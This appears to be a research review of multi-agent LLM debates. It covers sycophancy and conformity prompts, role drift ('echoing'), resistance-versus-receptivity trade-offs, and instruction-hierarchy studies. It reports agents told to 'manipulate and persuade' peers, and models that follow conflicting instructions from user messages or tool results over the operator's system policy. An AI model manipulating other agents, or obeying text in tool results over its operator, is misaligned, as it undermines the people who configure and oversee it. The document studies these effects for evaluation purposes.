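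The worst combinations usually consisted of very sycophantic agents, so the prompts seem to have worked in the expected direction. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing "peacemakers" and "troublemakers", but pairs of one Qwen and one Llama agent did best on CommonsenseQA when both were troublemakers.

The effects may have been small partly because there was little room for more harmful agreement. Single agents already got about 85% of CommonsenseQA right, so two agents would often have started with the same correct answer. When two Qwen agents without level prompts began with one right and the other wrong, they failed to finish with both right in 82% of cases, so telling an agent to please everyone could not have made that rate much worse.

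As with the percentages, the results don't show how agents responded to the instruction itself. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score how sycophantic agents were, and the scores correlated strongly (0.90) with how often agents abandoned correct answers. But they do not plot these scores against the prompted levels, so it is unclear whether level 6 produced more sycophantic agents than level 5. The levels also change the instructions about accuracy along with those about sycophancy, since the low levels insist on accuracy and the highest allows the agent to compromise it.

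Yao and colleagues wrote a similar scale for the judge, and it made little difference to accuracy. The judge had to choose one of the debaters' answers, and when the debaters disagree, an instruction to please them all gives it no reason to choose one over another.

### Agents told to defend their views gave them up more often

In another experiment, an instruction seems to have backfired. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) assigned nationalities to GPT-3.5 agents and asked them questions from GlobalOpinionQA, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union within ten years. Each agent first answered in private. The researchers excluded agents whose answers did not match surveys from their assigned country, had the rest discuss in groups of five, and then asked each one again in private.

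Some groups had instructions to collaborate. Others had instructions to debate, which included "You are tasked with defending your perspective" and told agents to counter one another's arguments. After a debate, fewer agents still held their original opinion:

| Opinions at the start | Agents counted | Kept their opinion after debate | Kept their opinion after collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | All five | 71% | 85% |
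| Four against one | The majority | 54% | 71% |
| Four against one | The lone dissenter | 47% | 56% |
| Three against two | The majority | 46% | 67% |
| Three against two | The minority | 41% | 60% |
| Two, two and one | The agent on its own | 31% | 29% |
| All five differ | All five | 19% | 33% |

Baltaji and colleagues list twelve comparisons between debate and collaboration, and the debaters kept their opinions less often in eleven. The exception is the lone agent in a group split two, two and one. Agents in both conditions received instructions, so the results don't show that telling agents to defend their views is worse than telling them nothing. The debate condition has 1,814 cases and the collaboration condition 1,069, so the two may not cover the same mix of questions.

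Some of the changes may have been reasonable. Agents who try to counter one another will probably hear more arguments against their own views, and a good argument is a fair reason to change one's mind on a question of opinion. But even when all five agents started out in agreement, 29% changed their opinion after debate, compared with 15% after collaboration. The instruction to counter others' arguments may have led agents to produce objections that none of them held at the start.

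Persuasion also can't explain what Baltaji and colleagues call confabulation, where an agent's final opinion matches neither its first answer nor anything said in the discussion. This happened in 15.6% of final answers after debate and 8.9% after collaboration. Random variation in the model's output probably accounts for part of both figures but does not explain the difference between them.

Baltaji and colleagues suggest that a long conversation can outweigh the role an agent received at the start. The model receives its own role and the other agents' messages as text in one prompt, and it may not distinguish between them. In one debate printed in the paper, an agent playing Spain introduced itself as the French agent. Such messages made up 3.1% of all messages in debates and 0.3% in collaborations. The researchers found these messages by searching for phrases in which an agent states its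 nationality, so the difference could be partly because debaters introduce themselves more often.

However, the first agent to speak in a discussion sometimes departed from its private answer before hearing anyone else, and this happened less often in debates. The instruction may well have helped agents defend their views in the opening message before the discussion undid the effect.

### An order to disagree and an order to persuade

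Newer models can follow an instruction to disagree almost perfectly when it applies to a single reply. In an additional experiment, Qian reused recorded debates between pairs drawn from GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines. At a chosen point, one agent received a private instruction to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The other agent then replied without that instruction, and the debate stopped.

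All 300 replies written under the instruction to disagree expressed disagreement, whereas 52% of replies at the same points in the original debates had expressed strong agreement. In response, the other agent's replies leaned towards disagreement 76% of the time, up from 26%, but it changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the original debates.

The objections had some effect on the partner beyond its wording. When Qwen3.8-27B rated its own earlier position on a scale from 1 to 7, it gave an average of 6.76 after neutral filler text, 6.26 after the original reply and 5.54 after the forced objection. Inkling's ratings hardly changed. Qian reports changes of answer only for the partner. The experiment therefore shows that an agent will argue against a message when asked, but not that the agent's own answer changes when it does.

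An instruction to persuade is harder to follow because success depends on the other agent. *To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) tested such an instruction in 480 debates about whether human activity or natural processes are the main cause of climate change. One agent, the Opponent, was told to argue for human causes, argue for natural causes or stay neutral. In half the debates, it was also told to manipulate and persuade the other agent, the Discussant, which had no assigned view. The debates covered all four pairings of GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in the two roles, and each lasted 20 rounds. Before and after each debate, both agents rated their position from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human causes).

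The persuasion instruction had no clear effect on the ratings. Discussants' ratings changed by an average of −0.50 points without it and −0.32 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.27). But this average is a poor measure of persuasion, because an Opponent arguing for human causes should raise the Discussant's rating and one arguing for natural causes should lower it. If the instruction made both more persuasive, the two effects could cancel out.

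The gap between the two agents' ratings avoids this problem. It grew by 0.23 points on average without the instruction and shrank by 0.21 with it (p = 0.06). The difference went in the same direction in all four combinations of models, though it was not statistically clear in any one of them. The instruction may have brought the agents closer together, but a narrower gap doesn't show which agent moved toward the other. Opponents with the instruction accepted the Discussant's argument in 86% of their turns, compared with 88% for those without it.

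Siahkamari and colleagues point out that the instruction set a goal without suggesting a tactic, and they cite earlier work in which more concrete prompts did increase persuasion. The instruction also made little sense for the third of Opponents that were told to be neutral, since they had no position to argue for.

### When an agent loses its role

The same debates show that an assigned position can fade. Opponents told to argue for natural causes rated their position at 2.59 on average before the debate and 3.89 after it, which put them past the midpoint of 3 and on the side they were supposed to argue against. Neutral Opponents also moved towards human causes, from 3.86 to 4.58. Both groups moved towards the scientific consensus, which the models presumably learned in training. Some of this movement may reflect the models' own view showing up in the separate rating, rather than a failure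 to argue the assigned side.

Agents can also lose a role that has nothing to do with facts. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer agent negotiate with a seller agent over a car, a hotel room or business supplies. They counted it as echoing when an agent dropped its role and began to speak or act like its partner. For example, a customer booking a room started to propose packages as if it were the hotel. Across more than 2,500 conversations with 22 model configurations as the customer, echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% by model. About 93% of the conversations still ended in a deal, so a designer who checked only task completion would have missed the problem.

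Researchers wrote the customer agent's prompt at three strengths. The weakest prompt for the hotel task was "You are a customer agent booking a hotel room." The strongest added that the agent should look for good value, represented only the customer's interests and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue. Stronger prompts modestly reduced echoing overall, but the effect varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed its partner in 64% to 73% of conversations whichever prompt it received. The hotel prompt did not explicitly forbid the customer agent to speak as the hotel, so a more direct instruction might have worked better.

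Letting models reason for longer made no difference to echoing rates, which stayed at about 33%, within 0.2 percentage points, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The rate for models without reasoning was 38%. The task did make a difference, with GPT-4o losing its role in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that customers echoed more than sellers, and they suspect this is because training prepares models mainly to speak for a business.

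Echoing typically began around the agent's eighth turn, but it tended to start earlier in the models that rarely echoed. Other research links lost instructions to long conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted from its assigned personality within eight rounds of conversation with itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues suspected the system prompt receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows.

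*SPASM* (2026) hypothesizes instead that when two agents in conversation read the same transcript with the same labels, one may treat its partner's words as its own and continue in the partner's voice. The partner may then drift in response, so a small slip can grow. This could explain why an agent playing Spain would speak for France. If this is right, labeling the transcript from each agent's own point of view should help more than a firmer instruction.

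Current models can still drift in long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested how well 23 models kept their default assistant manner, rather than an assigned role, over long programming sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others after dozens of steps, and one stayed nearly constant. A short exchange inserted just before the next request strengthened the default manner in all 23, so reminding an agent late in a conversation may work when an instruction at the beginning has lost its effect.

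Shekkizhar and colleagues tried something similar by making agents state their role in a separate field of every reply. This reduced echoing to about 9% in GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Some of those models already had low rates, so the reduction is smaller than a comparison with the 70% maximum suggests. Refreshing the agents' identities every few turns disrupted the conversation.

### Why some prompts work

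| Instruction | Models | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree X% of the time | Mainly GPT-3.5 | Exam questions and puzzles | Agreement changed; accuracy rose a lot, a little or hardly at all, depending on the debate design |
| Eight levels of sycophancy | Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Factual and commonsense questions | Accuracy changed by a few points at most |
| Defend your perspective | GPT-3.5 | Opinions of national personas | Speakers held firmer at the start, but more agents changed their opinion by the end |
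| Oppose this message | GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling | Opinion questions | Every reply disagreed; partners rarely changed their answers |
| Manipulate and persuade | GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Climate change | No clear effect |
| Represent only the customer | 22 configurations from four developers | Sales negotiations | Modest improvement overall; none to speak of in Gemini 2.5 Flash |

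Agents obeyed most when told to do something specific in their next reply. "Oppose the central conclusion of this message" leaves little to interpret, and a reader can easily check whether the agent did it. An agent told to "persuade" has to find a method, and one told to "be stubborn" has to decide which behavior to change. An instruction to defend a view falls in between, because it specifies what the agent should say in the discussion but not what it should answer in private afterwards.

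The time between the instruction and the measurement probably matters too. Qian measured disagreement in the next reply, while Baltaji and colleagues asked for opinions again after a full discussion, and Siahkamari and colleagues did so after 20 rounds. The debate instruction worked better in opening messages and echoing began late, both of which fit this explanation.

The settings also differed in how much behavior could change. Multi-Persona began with a devil that always disagreed, so asking for agreement could change a great deal. In Qian's main experiment, pairs of GPT-5.6 Terra agents reported strong agreement in 87% of replies even without an instruction about tone, so a friendly instruction could raise agreement far less than a hostile one could lower it. Testing an instruction in only one direction can therefore make a model look much less responsive than it is. This can't fully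 explain why "Please be stubborn" failed, because agents in that experiment could have changed far fewer answers than they did.

When an agent obeys a prompt to agree more or less with its peers, its accuracy may rise or fall depending on how often the peers are right, which varies by task. If the peers are right on some questions and wrong on others, the prompt may change many answers but leave overall accuracy unchanged.

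Most of these experiments differ in wording, task and measurement as well as model, so it is hard to tell how much the model matters. The echoing experiment provides the best evidence because it gave many models the same prompts and tasks. GPT-5 lost its role in 2% to 10% of conversations, depending on the task, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost it in roughly two thirds regardless of the prompt. In that experiment, at least, choosing a different model would have reduced role loss far more than rewriting the instruction.

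## Why an instruction to resist wrong peers also blocks right ones

Some prompt changes aim to stop an agent from dropping a correct answer because its peers agree on a wrong one, rather than to set how often it yields. Two research groups published four such remedies in 2024 and 2025 and reported that each reduced conformity. When other researchers later tested the remedies with correct peers as well, the remedies also made agents less likely to accept a correction.

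### Four remedies for conformity

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) placed small open-weight models at the end of a dialogue in which up to nine other participants had given the same wrong answer. On factual questions, they tested each model only on those it had answered correctly on its own, so they could measure how often it abandoned a correct answer but not how often it would have accepted a correction.

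One remedy, Devil's Advocate, adds a participant who gives a different wrong answer. The idea comes from research on human groups, which found that open dissent encourages independent thinking. The extra participant clearly reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3. It had less effect on Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed less to begin with.

The other remedy, Question Distillation, is also a structural control rather than an instruction. It came from an analysis of attention weights, which indicate how heavily a model draws on each part of the prompt. In one printed example, Llama 3 drew heavily on the repeated wrong letter. Zhu and colleagues replaced the separate statements with a single line saying that everyone so far had chosen B, and conformity fell substantially.

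Weng and colleagues instead proposed two instructions and tested them on BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions about reasoning and language. In separate trials, an agent answers each question alone, after six correct peers, and after six wrong ones. BenchForm also includes the Doubt protocol, in which the peers are wrong until the last round and then correct, and the Trust protocol, in which they are correct until the last round and then wrong.

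Empowered Persona replaces the usual "You are a helpful assistant" with a description of an independent thinker who checks other people's answers. Reflection, the follow-up message that asks an agent to double-check its answer, also tells it to "prioritize your independent judgment". The main measure of success was the independence rate, the share of initially correct answers that stay correct under both Trust and Doubt:

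| Model | No remedy | Empowered Persona | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 28.6% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 74.6% | 84.6% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 51.0% | 70.9% | 73.5% |

These are large gains, though Reflection did not help in every case. Under Trust, Qwen2-72B lost 45.0% of its correct answers with Reflection and 30.5% without it.

The independence rate also excludes every question that the agent first got wrong. An agent that ignored its peers would score 100%, apart from random variation in its answers. When all six peers were right, Llama3.1-405B corrected 29.0% of its wrong answers without the persona but only 13.2% with it, even though the persona's prompt asks the agent to be "open to agreeing with others when their answers are correct". Weng and colleagues acknowledge that following correct peers can be useful, but they list this drop among the persona's successes.

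### The same remedies with correct peers

In August 2026, Hussain and Nielbo tested versions of all four remedies with both wrong and correct peers. They used 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, and 14,042 questions from MMLU, 427 from GPQA and 4,326 from SimpleQA. Each model answered under 19 conditions. One had no peers, five applied increasing pressure from wrong peers, and one had four correct peers. The other twelve covered six methods, each tested once with wrong peers and once with correct ones.

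Without any remedy, four wrong peers who agreed with one another reversed 22.8% of the models' correct answers on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA and 71.0% on SimpleQA. The effects of the remedies, in percentage points, were:

| Method | MMLU: Resistance | MMLU: Receptivity | GPQA: Resistance | GPQA: Receptivity | SimpleQA: Resistance | SimpleQA: Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
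| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Hussain and Nielbo call the first five "snap" methods because the agent has to answer at once, with a single letter on the multiple-choice questions. Receptivity fell in every case. Reflection protected correct answers best on MMLU, but it lowered Receptivity by almost two points for each point of Resistance it added.

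Hussain and Nielbo then plotted each condition by its Receptivity and Resistance. The five snap methods and the condition without a remedy lie close to a downward-sloping line. The line's R², the share of the variation in Resistance that it accounts for, is 0.88 on MMLU, 0.80 on GPQA and 0.90 on SimpleQA. Fitting the same line to the published averages gives a loss of about two points of Receptivity for each additional point of Resistance on MMLU, and about one on SimpleQA. When fitted to one model at a time, the line slopes downward for 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and for all 23 on the other two sets, so the pattern is not a product of averaging over very different models.

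The line is approximate, however, and rests on only six data points. On MMLU, Question Distillation lies about two points of Resistance above it and loses only slightly more Receptivity than it gains in Resistance. A designer would have good reason to prefer it to Empowered Persona, which gained slightly less Resistance and lost considerably more Receptivity. The evidence suggests that the trade-off is hard to escape, but how much Receptivity is lost for a given gain in Resistance varies with the prompt's wording.

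This experiment's version of Question Distillation also differs from the original. The agent still read four separate statements, and the prompt added an instruction to "ignore how the other assistants framed their answers". Hussain and Nielbo also changed Devil's Advocate by having one of the four peers dissent instead of adding another participant. On MMLU, the gain in Resistance from Devil's Advocate could easily be chance, and Resistance fell in 14 of the 23 models. At least in these models, dissent seems to have helped mainly when the dissenter was right. A dissenter who gave the correct answer lowered conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16.0 on SimpleQA.

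### A prompt that was meant to be fair

Hussain and Nielbo designed their own prompt, Anchored Reconsideration, to improve both Resistance and Receptivity by requiring a specific reason for changing an answer. On MMLU, it raised Resistance by 4.9 points but lowered Receptivity by 10.7, the same kind of trade-off as with the older remedies.

The wording is less even-handed than it looks, because the agent needs a reason to change its answer but none to keep it. The peers give no reasons, so an agent that followed the instruction strictly would have to find the argument for their answer itself, and in this experiment it had no room to write one down. The prompt also refers to "your answer" without including the agent's earlier answer. A more balanced instruction might ask the agent to look for an argument on each side and let it write before choosing. The result is good evidence against this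 particular prompt but weaker evidence against balanced prompts in general.

Hussain and Nielbo's versions of Weng and colleagues' remedies were also more one-sided than the originals. The persona prompt left out the request to be open to correct peers, and Reflection had no separate turn. Hussain and Nielbo acknowledge that multi-turn versions might perform differently, and they list the scripted peers and the single template per condition as limitations. They also had no condition with an irrelevant extra sentence to measure how much adding any text changes the answers.

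The effect also varies a good deal between models, which the averages obscure. Empowered Persona was meant to raise Resistance, but on MMLU it lowered Resistance in 8 of the 23 models. A designer who copied the prompt without testing it could get an agent that is worse on both measures.

### When the trade is worth making

Losing Receptivity may be acceptable if the agent's peers are usually wrong when they disagree with it. Consider only the questions on which the peers are unanimous and exactly one side is right, either the agent or the group. Let q be the share of these on which the agent is right. If a remedy adds g points of Resistance and removes l points of Receptivity, the change in accuracy on these questions is

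q × g − (1 − q) × l.

The remedy helps when q is greater than l / (g + l). For Reflection on MMLU, that is 15.3 / (7.9 + 15.3), or about 66%. On SimpleQA it is 8.0 / (10.0 + 8.0), or about 44%. The same calculation for the other instructions gives:

| Method | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question Distillation | 53% | 58% | 22% |
| Empowered Persona | 68% | 57% | 54% |
| Reflection | 66% | 66% | 44% |
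| Anchored Reconsideration | 69% | 71% | 52% |

These figures are rough. Reflection's break-even point on MMLU would be 50% if its gain and loss were both at the favorable ends of their 95% intervals, and 81% if both were at the unfavorable ends. On SimpleQA, the corresponding range is 30% to 60%. The 22% for Question Distillation comes from two changes too small to distinguish from zero.

A break-even point of 66% is high. On questions where the peers are unanimous, q exceeds one half only if the agent is more accurate than the group, and to reach 66% the agent must be right about twice as often as the peers when they disagree with it. An agent will seldom manage that against four peers of similar ability on a test they mostly pass, because they are usually right when they all agree. Reflection therefore suits an agent that is clearly better than its peers, or one whose peers may be faulty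 or hostile.

The lower figure for SimpleQA is misleading on its own, because the models answered only 9.4% of its questions correctly without help. Even if the peers were unanimously wrong on every question the agent got right, reflection would still lower overall accuracy if they were unanimously right on more than about 13% of the questions it got wrong.

The net effect on a whole test may also be small. If an agent gets 75% of MMLU questions right, and its peers are unanimously wrong on a fifth of those and unanimously right on a fifth of the rest, then q is 75% and Reflection raises accuracy by about 0.4 points. If the peers are better, and are unanimously wrong on only a tenth of the questions the agent gets right and unanimously right on three tenths of those it gets wrong, then q is 50% and Reflection lowers accuracy by about 0.6 points. Both estimates assume that the average effects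 apply equally to all questions, which is unlikely because real peers will more often agree on the right answer when a question is easy.

### Whether wrong peers are more persuasive

A designer might favor Resistance if wrong peers did more harm than right peers did good. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) report a large difference of this kind in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. They gave 2,500 multiple-choice questions to four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered alone, read scripted responses from six peers, and answered again with its first answer still in the conversation. They called a change from a correct answer to a wrong one a harmful revision, and a change from wrong to correct a beneficial revision.

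One study compared unanimous groups with a mixed group in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Unanimously wrong peers raised the rate of harmful revision from 15.6% to 62.9% (47.3 points), while unanimously right peers raised the rate of beneficial revision from 32.7% to 51.5% (only 18.8 points).

Qu and colleagues offer two explanations. The peers in their experiments stated answers without reasons, which might create doubt without helping a model solve the question. The questions a model first got wrong were probably also harder. The comparison with a mixed group matters too, because the right answer already had three votes in that group and no other answer had more than one. This left less room for a unanimous right group to improve results and more room for a unanimous wrong group to worsen them.

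Comparing the final rates avoids this problem and makes the gap much smaller. The table also includes the averages for Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models, where the losses include answers that changed to something the peers did not suggest:

| Models and questions | Correct answers lost to wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by right peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, seven sets | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B, seven sets | 61.3% | 39.9% |
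| Gemma-2-9B, seven sets | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, seven sets | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| 23 models, MMLU | 25.1% | 59.6% |
| 23 models, GPQA | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| 23 models, SimpleQA | 82.2% | 94.3% |

Three of the four models Qu and colleagues tested were easier to mislead than to correct, but the models Hussain and Nielbo tested were, on average, easier to correct than to mislead on all three sets. The experiments differ in model size, number of peers, questions, and whether the agent could see its first answer, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Being easier to mislead than to correct does not seem to be a general property of LLMs, so a designer should measure both rates on the model in question.

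Wrong peers can also do harm that neither Resistance nor Receptivity measures. When Qu and colleagues' models began with a wrong answer and all six peers agreed on a wrong one, the models ended with the peers' answer 56.8% of the time. Such a change doesn't lower that agent's accuracy, but it removes a disagreement that might have revealed the error.

Reflection within a conversation also reduced both harmful and beneficial revision. Qu and colleagues added a third turn in which the agent reconsidered its answer in light of the conversation so far. Harmful revision under wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, and beneficial revision under right peers fell from 52.7% to 33.4%. The agents mostly went back to their first answers, more often after a harmful revision than after a beneficial one. This trade-off is somewhat better than Reflection's on MMLU, with a break-even point of about 46%.

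### What wording cannot add

Hussain and Nielbo attribute the trade-off to the information available to the agent. An agent that has to answer immediately has only its own inclination and its peers' answer, and four wrong peers use the same sentences as four right ones. An instruction can make the agent favor one source over the other, but it can't identify which source is right on a given question.

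Signal detection theory, a way of analyzing decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes criterion from sensitivity. The criterion is how much evidence somebody needs before saying yes, and sensitivity is how well the evidence separates cases where yes is correct from cases where it isn't. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that attempts to bias models' judgments of texts mainly moved the criterion and left sensitivity roughly unchanged. Those judgments did not involve peers, but an instruction to resist peers could well have the same effect, making a model less likely to agree with any peer, right or wrong, without making it much better at telling which peers are right.

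In a hypothetical example, an agent has given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. It is unsure about 30 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones. Its peers always disagree with it, and they are right whenever it is wrong.

| When the agent yields | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| On a random half of all its answers | 50% | 50% |
| Whenever it is unsure | 70% | 60% |
| On a random half of the answers it is unsure about | 85% | 30% |

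An instruction that moves the agent from the second row to the third makes it more stubborn: it gains 15 points of Resistance and loses 30 of Receptivity, the same two-to-one ratio of loss to gain as on MMLU. To improve on both measures from the second row, the agent would need a way to distinguish right from wrong among the answers it is unsure about, and no instruction about peers provides that.

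An agent in the first row, by contrast, could improve on both measures by starting to use its own uncertainty, which is evidence it already has. Wording cannot supply evidence, but that rules out improving both measures through wording only if the agent already uses its evidence about as well as it can.

Hussain and Nielbo come close to claiming this when they write that the failure "is not that models weigh their peers badly". Their data do show that models use some evidence of their own. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, conformity to wrong peers fell steeply as accuracy rose (correlation −0.92), though partly because correct answers on hard subjects include more lucky guesses. The models knew less on GPQA than on MMLU, and least on SimpleQA. Across those three benchmarks, Resistance without any remedy fell from 74.9% to 41.1% to 17.8%, while Receptivity rose from 59.6% to 70.0% to 94.3%.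 An agent that relied less on its own answers when it knew less would show this pattern.

But some training methods have raised both measures, which suggests that the models don't use their evidence as well as possible. A prompt might achieve part of the same improvement, for instance by telling the agent to estimate its confidence before it considers its peers, but none of the five snap methods includes this step.

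The argument also holds only when peers give the agent nothing to check. If a peer shows a calculation, an agent told to look for errors in it has a way to tell right peers from wrong ones. Hussain and Nielbo's comparison of methods did not test this because its peers only stated their answers.

### Reasoning before answering

Only one method improved both measures, and it lets the agent produce its own evidence. The agent was told to "Work through the question yourself, step by step, before deciding" and could write up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) before answering. On a sample of questions from all MMLU subjects, Resistance rose by 2.6 points and Receptivity by 2.2, but chance could explain either change.

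Hussain and Nielbo then divided the subjects by whether a person could typically work out the answer from the question and general principles. They classified 20 subjects as derivable, including mathematics, physics and formal logic, and 37 as recall, including history and law. On the derivable subjects, reasoning raised Resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and Receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. On the recall subjects, reasoning did not clearly change either measure.

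They made this division after seeing the results, which is normally a reason for suspicion, so they gave the written rule to a rater who knew nothing else about the experiment. The rater agreed on 56 of the 57 subjects. The difference between the two groups also appeared in each half of the list. Still, the 95% interval for the gain in Receptivity runs from 0.4 to 19.2 points, and no one has yet repeated the comparison with new questions.

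Reasoning did not remove the trade-off on the other two sets. SimpleQA questions are about facts that an agent either remembers or doesn't. GPQA answers can often be derived, but these models usually got them wrong, and a wrong derivation makes an agent more confident in a wrong answer. On GPQA, reasoning raised Resistance by 4.7 points and lowered Receptivity by 10.0.

Even on the derivable subjects, the results may be weak evidence of how agents treat their peers. The agents gave their first answers without written reasoning, and those answers decided whether a question counted toward Resistance or Receptivity. When allowed to reason, an agent might solve some of the questions it first got wrong even if it ignored its peers, and each of those would count as accepting a correction. The experiment has no condition in which agents reason without peers, so it can't separate better reasoning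 from better use of peers.

Qu and colleagues had their models reason step by step both before and after seeing peers' answers, so the first answers had the same benefit. Reasoning reduced harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% when all peers were wrong, but it also reduced beneficial revision when peers were mixed or right. The first round of reasoning stayed in the conversation, and a model that had reasoned its way to a wrong answer tended to keep it. This supports the view that much of the gain in Receptivity on MMLU came from solving the questions rather than responding better to peers. The smaller models may also have reasoned worse.

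Another weakness of reasoning with the peers' answers in view is that those answers can influence the argument itself, and readers may not be able to tell when they have. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of models that tell users what they want to hear, compared written reasoning with and without a biasing prompt. Length, sentence structure and sentiment barely differed, although the study found subtle distortions in how the arguments held together. Having agents answer before they see their peers' answers would remove this influence from the first answer, but that requires control over the order of the conversation.

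On derivable subjects, the instruction to "reason first" led to more correct answers both when peers were right and when they were wrong, so it succeeded by the measure most designers care about. But the instruction concerns the task and does not mention peers, so the result doesn't show that a meta-instruction can make an agent selective. The added sentence also wasn't the only change, since the snap conditions allowed no written reasoning. One of the 23 models, OLMo 2, ignored the instruction and replied with only a letter. The sentence may make no difference in models that always reason before they answer.

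Hussain and Nielbo expect, but have not tested, that retrieval or a tool would do better than reasoning on questions where the model can't derive the answer, because the evidence would come from outside the model. A search could settle a SimpleQA question that reasoning can't, provided the agent finds a reliable source and believes it over its peers.

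## Cues that outweigh the instruction

An agent that reads an instruction about its peers also reads the peers' answers, and often their number, names, credentials and arguments. If it then follows the peers instead of the instruction, there are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The instruction is too vague | A precise instruction succeeds where a vague one fails |
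| Training has made deference a default | Agents defer even when nothing in the prompt asks them to, and most of all to the sort of people they learned to please |
| Models don't rank system instructions above social cues | Even clear system instructions lose to other text, though less often in models trained to rank them |
| The agent lacks evidence of its own | Agents defer less when they know the answer, and cues unrelated to accuracy have no effect |

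Most experiments add a cue and record whether the agent's answers change, without telling the agent to disregard it. They show that the cue has influence. Few experiments have given the agent both a cue and an instruction to disregard it, which is necessary to show that the cue outweighs the instruction.

### Clear instructions can lose

Models also disregard instructions that leave little to interpret, so vagueness can't explain every failure. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of contradictory formatting instructions, such as one to write at least ten sentences and another to write fewer than five. The system prompt contained one instruction, and the user's message contained the other along with one of 100 everyday writing tasks. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, the system prompt should take precedence.

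When given only one instruction, the models followed it in 80% to 91% of replies. When two instructions conflicted, GPT-4o followed the one in the system prompt in 47% of replies, GPT-4o mini in 43%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 20%, and the Llama and Qwen models in 7% to 14%. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised GPT-4o's rate to 64%, but Qwen 7B's only to 12%.

Precise wording may still help. When ordered to oppose a message, Qian's agents did so in all 300 replies, while "Please be stubborn" changed almost no answers. But designers can't assume that a precise instruction will outweigh everything else in the prompt.

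Geng and colleagues then tested whether models respond to social rank. They put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority. The table gives the share of replies that followed the higher-ranking instruction, out of those that followed exactly one:

| Model | System prompt over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
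|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social hierarchies influence models more than the division between system prompt and user does. They suggest that models learn these hierarchies from pretraining text, but learn the system role in a later and much smaller stage of training.

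The table supports this most clearly for consensus. In the social conditions, each instruction appeared on both sides and in both orders, so a cue with no influence should score about 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well below 50% for the CEO and for *Nature*, so it more often followed the intern and the blog. Much of the contrast in the table therefore comes from the system prompt's poor results rather than the strength of the social cues.

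The experiment also never set a social cue against a system instruction. It compared the system prompt with the user in one set of conversations and the majority with the minority in another, so the results don't show whether a majority would override the system prompt.

### Position matters as well as role

A system prompt comes before the user's message, has a special role in the conversation format, and usually reads like a policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated the effects of these features in 14 open-weight models, scoring almost 1.9 million replies. They put conflicting instructions in the operator's policy, a configuration file, the user's message, a tool result and a saved note. In one example, the instruction in each source specified a different capitalization style, and Qwen3-8B followed the one in the tool result.

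Among replies that followed one of two conflicting lines, 72% to 95% followed the first when both lines were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages. When a policy in the system prompt conflicted with a later line, every Qwen model followed the later line most of the time. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-14B followed the policy in only 6% of these conflicts and Qwen3.5-27B in 42%. Models in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, followed the policy in most conflicts, at least when the model took an action. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system and developer messages above the user's.

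So some models do prioritize system instructions, probably because of how they were trained. Position may also explain part of the earlier result for Qwen 7B, since Geng and colleagues always put the system instruction before the user's. Meta-instructions usually have the same disadvantage, because they come at the top of the prompt, before the peers' answers.

The system role may even be a disadvantage. On tasks about which tool to call or where to write a file, Laddha and colleagues also sent the policy as a labelled user message in the same position. Every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system role, by 6 to 49 percentage points. A designer could therefore try moving a meta-instruction into the user's message, or repeating it after the peers' answers, though these experiments did not test either change on instructions about peers.

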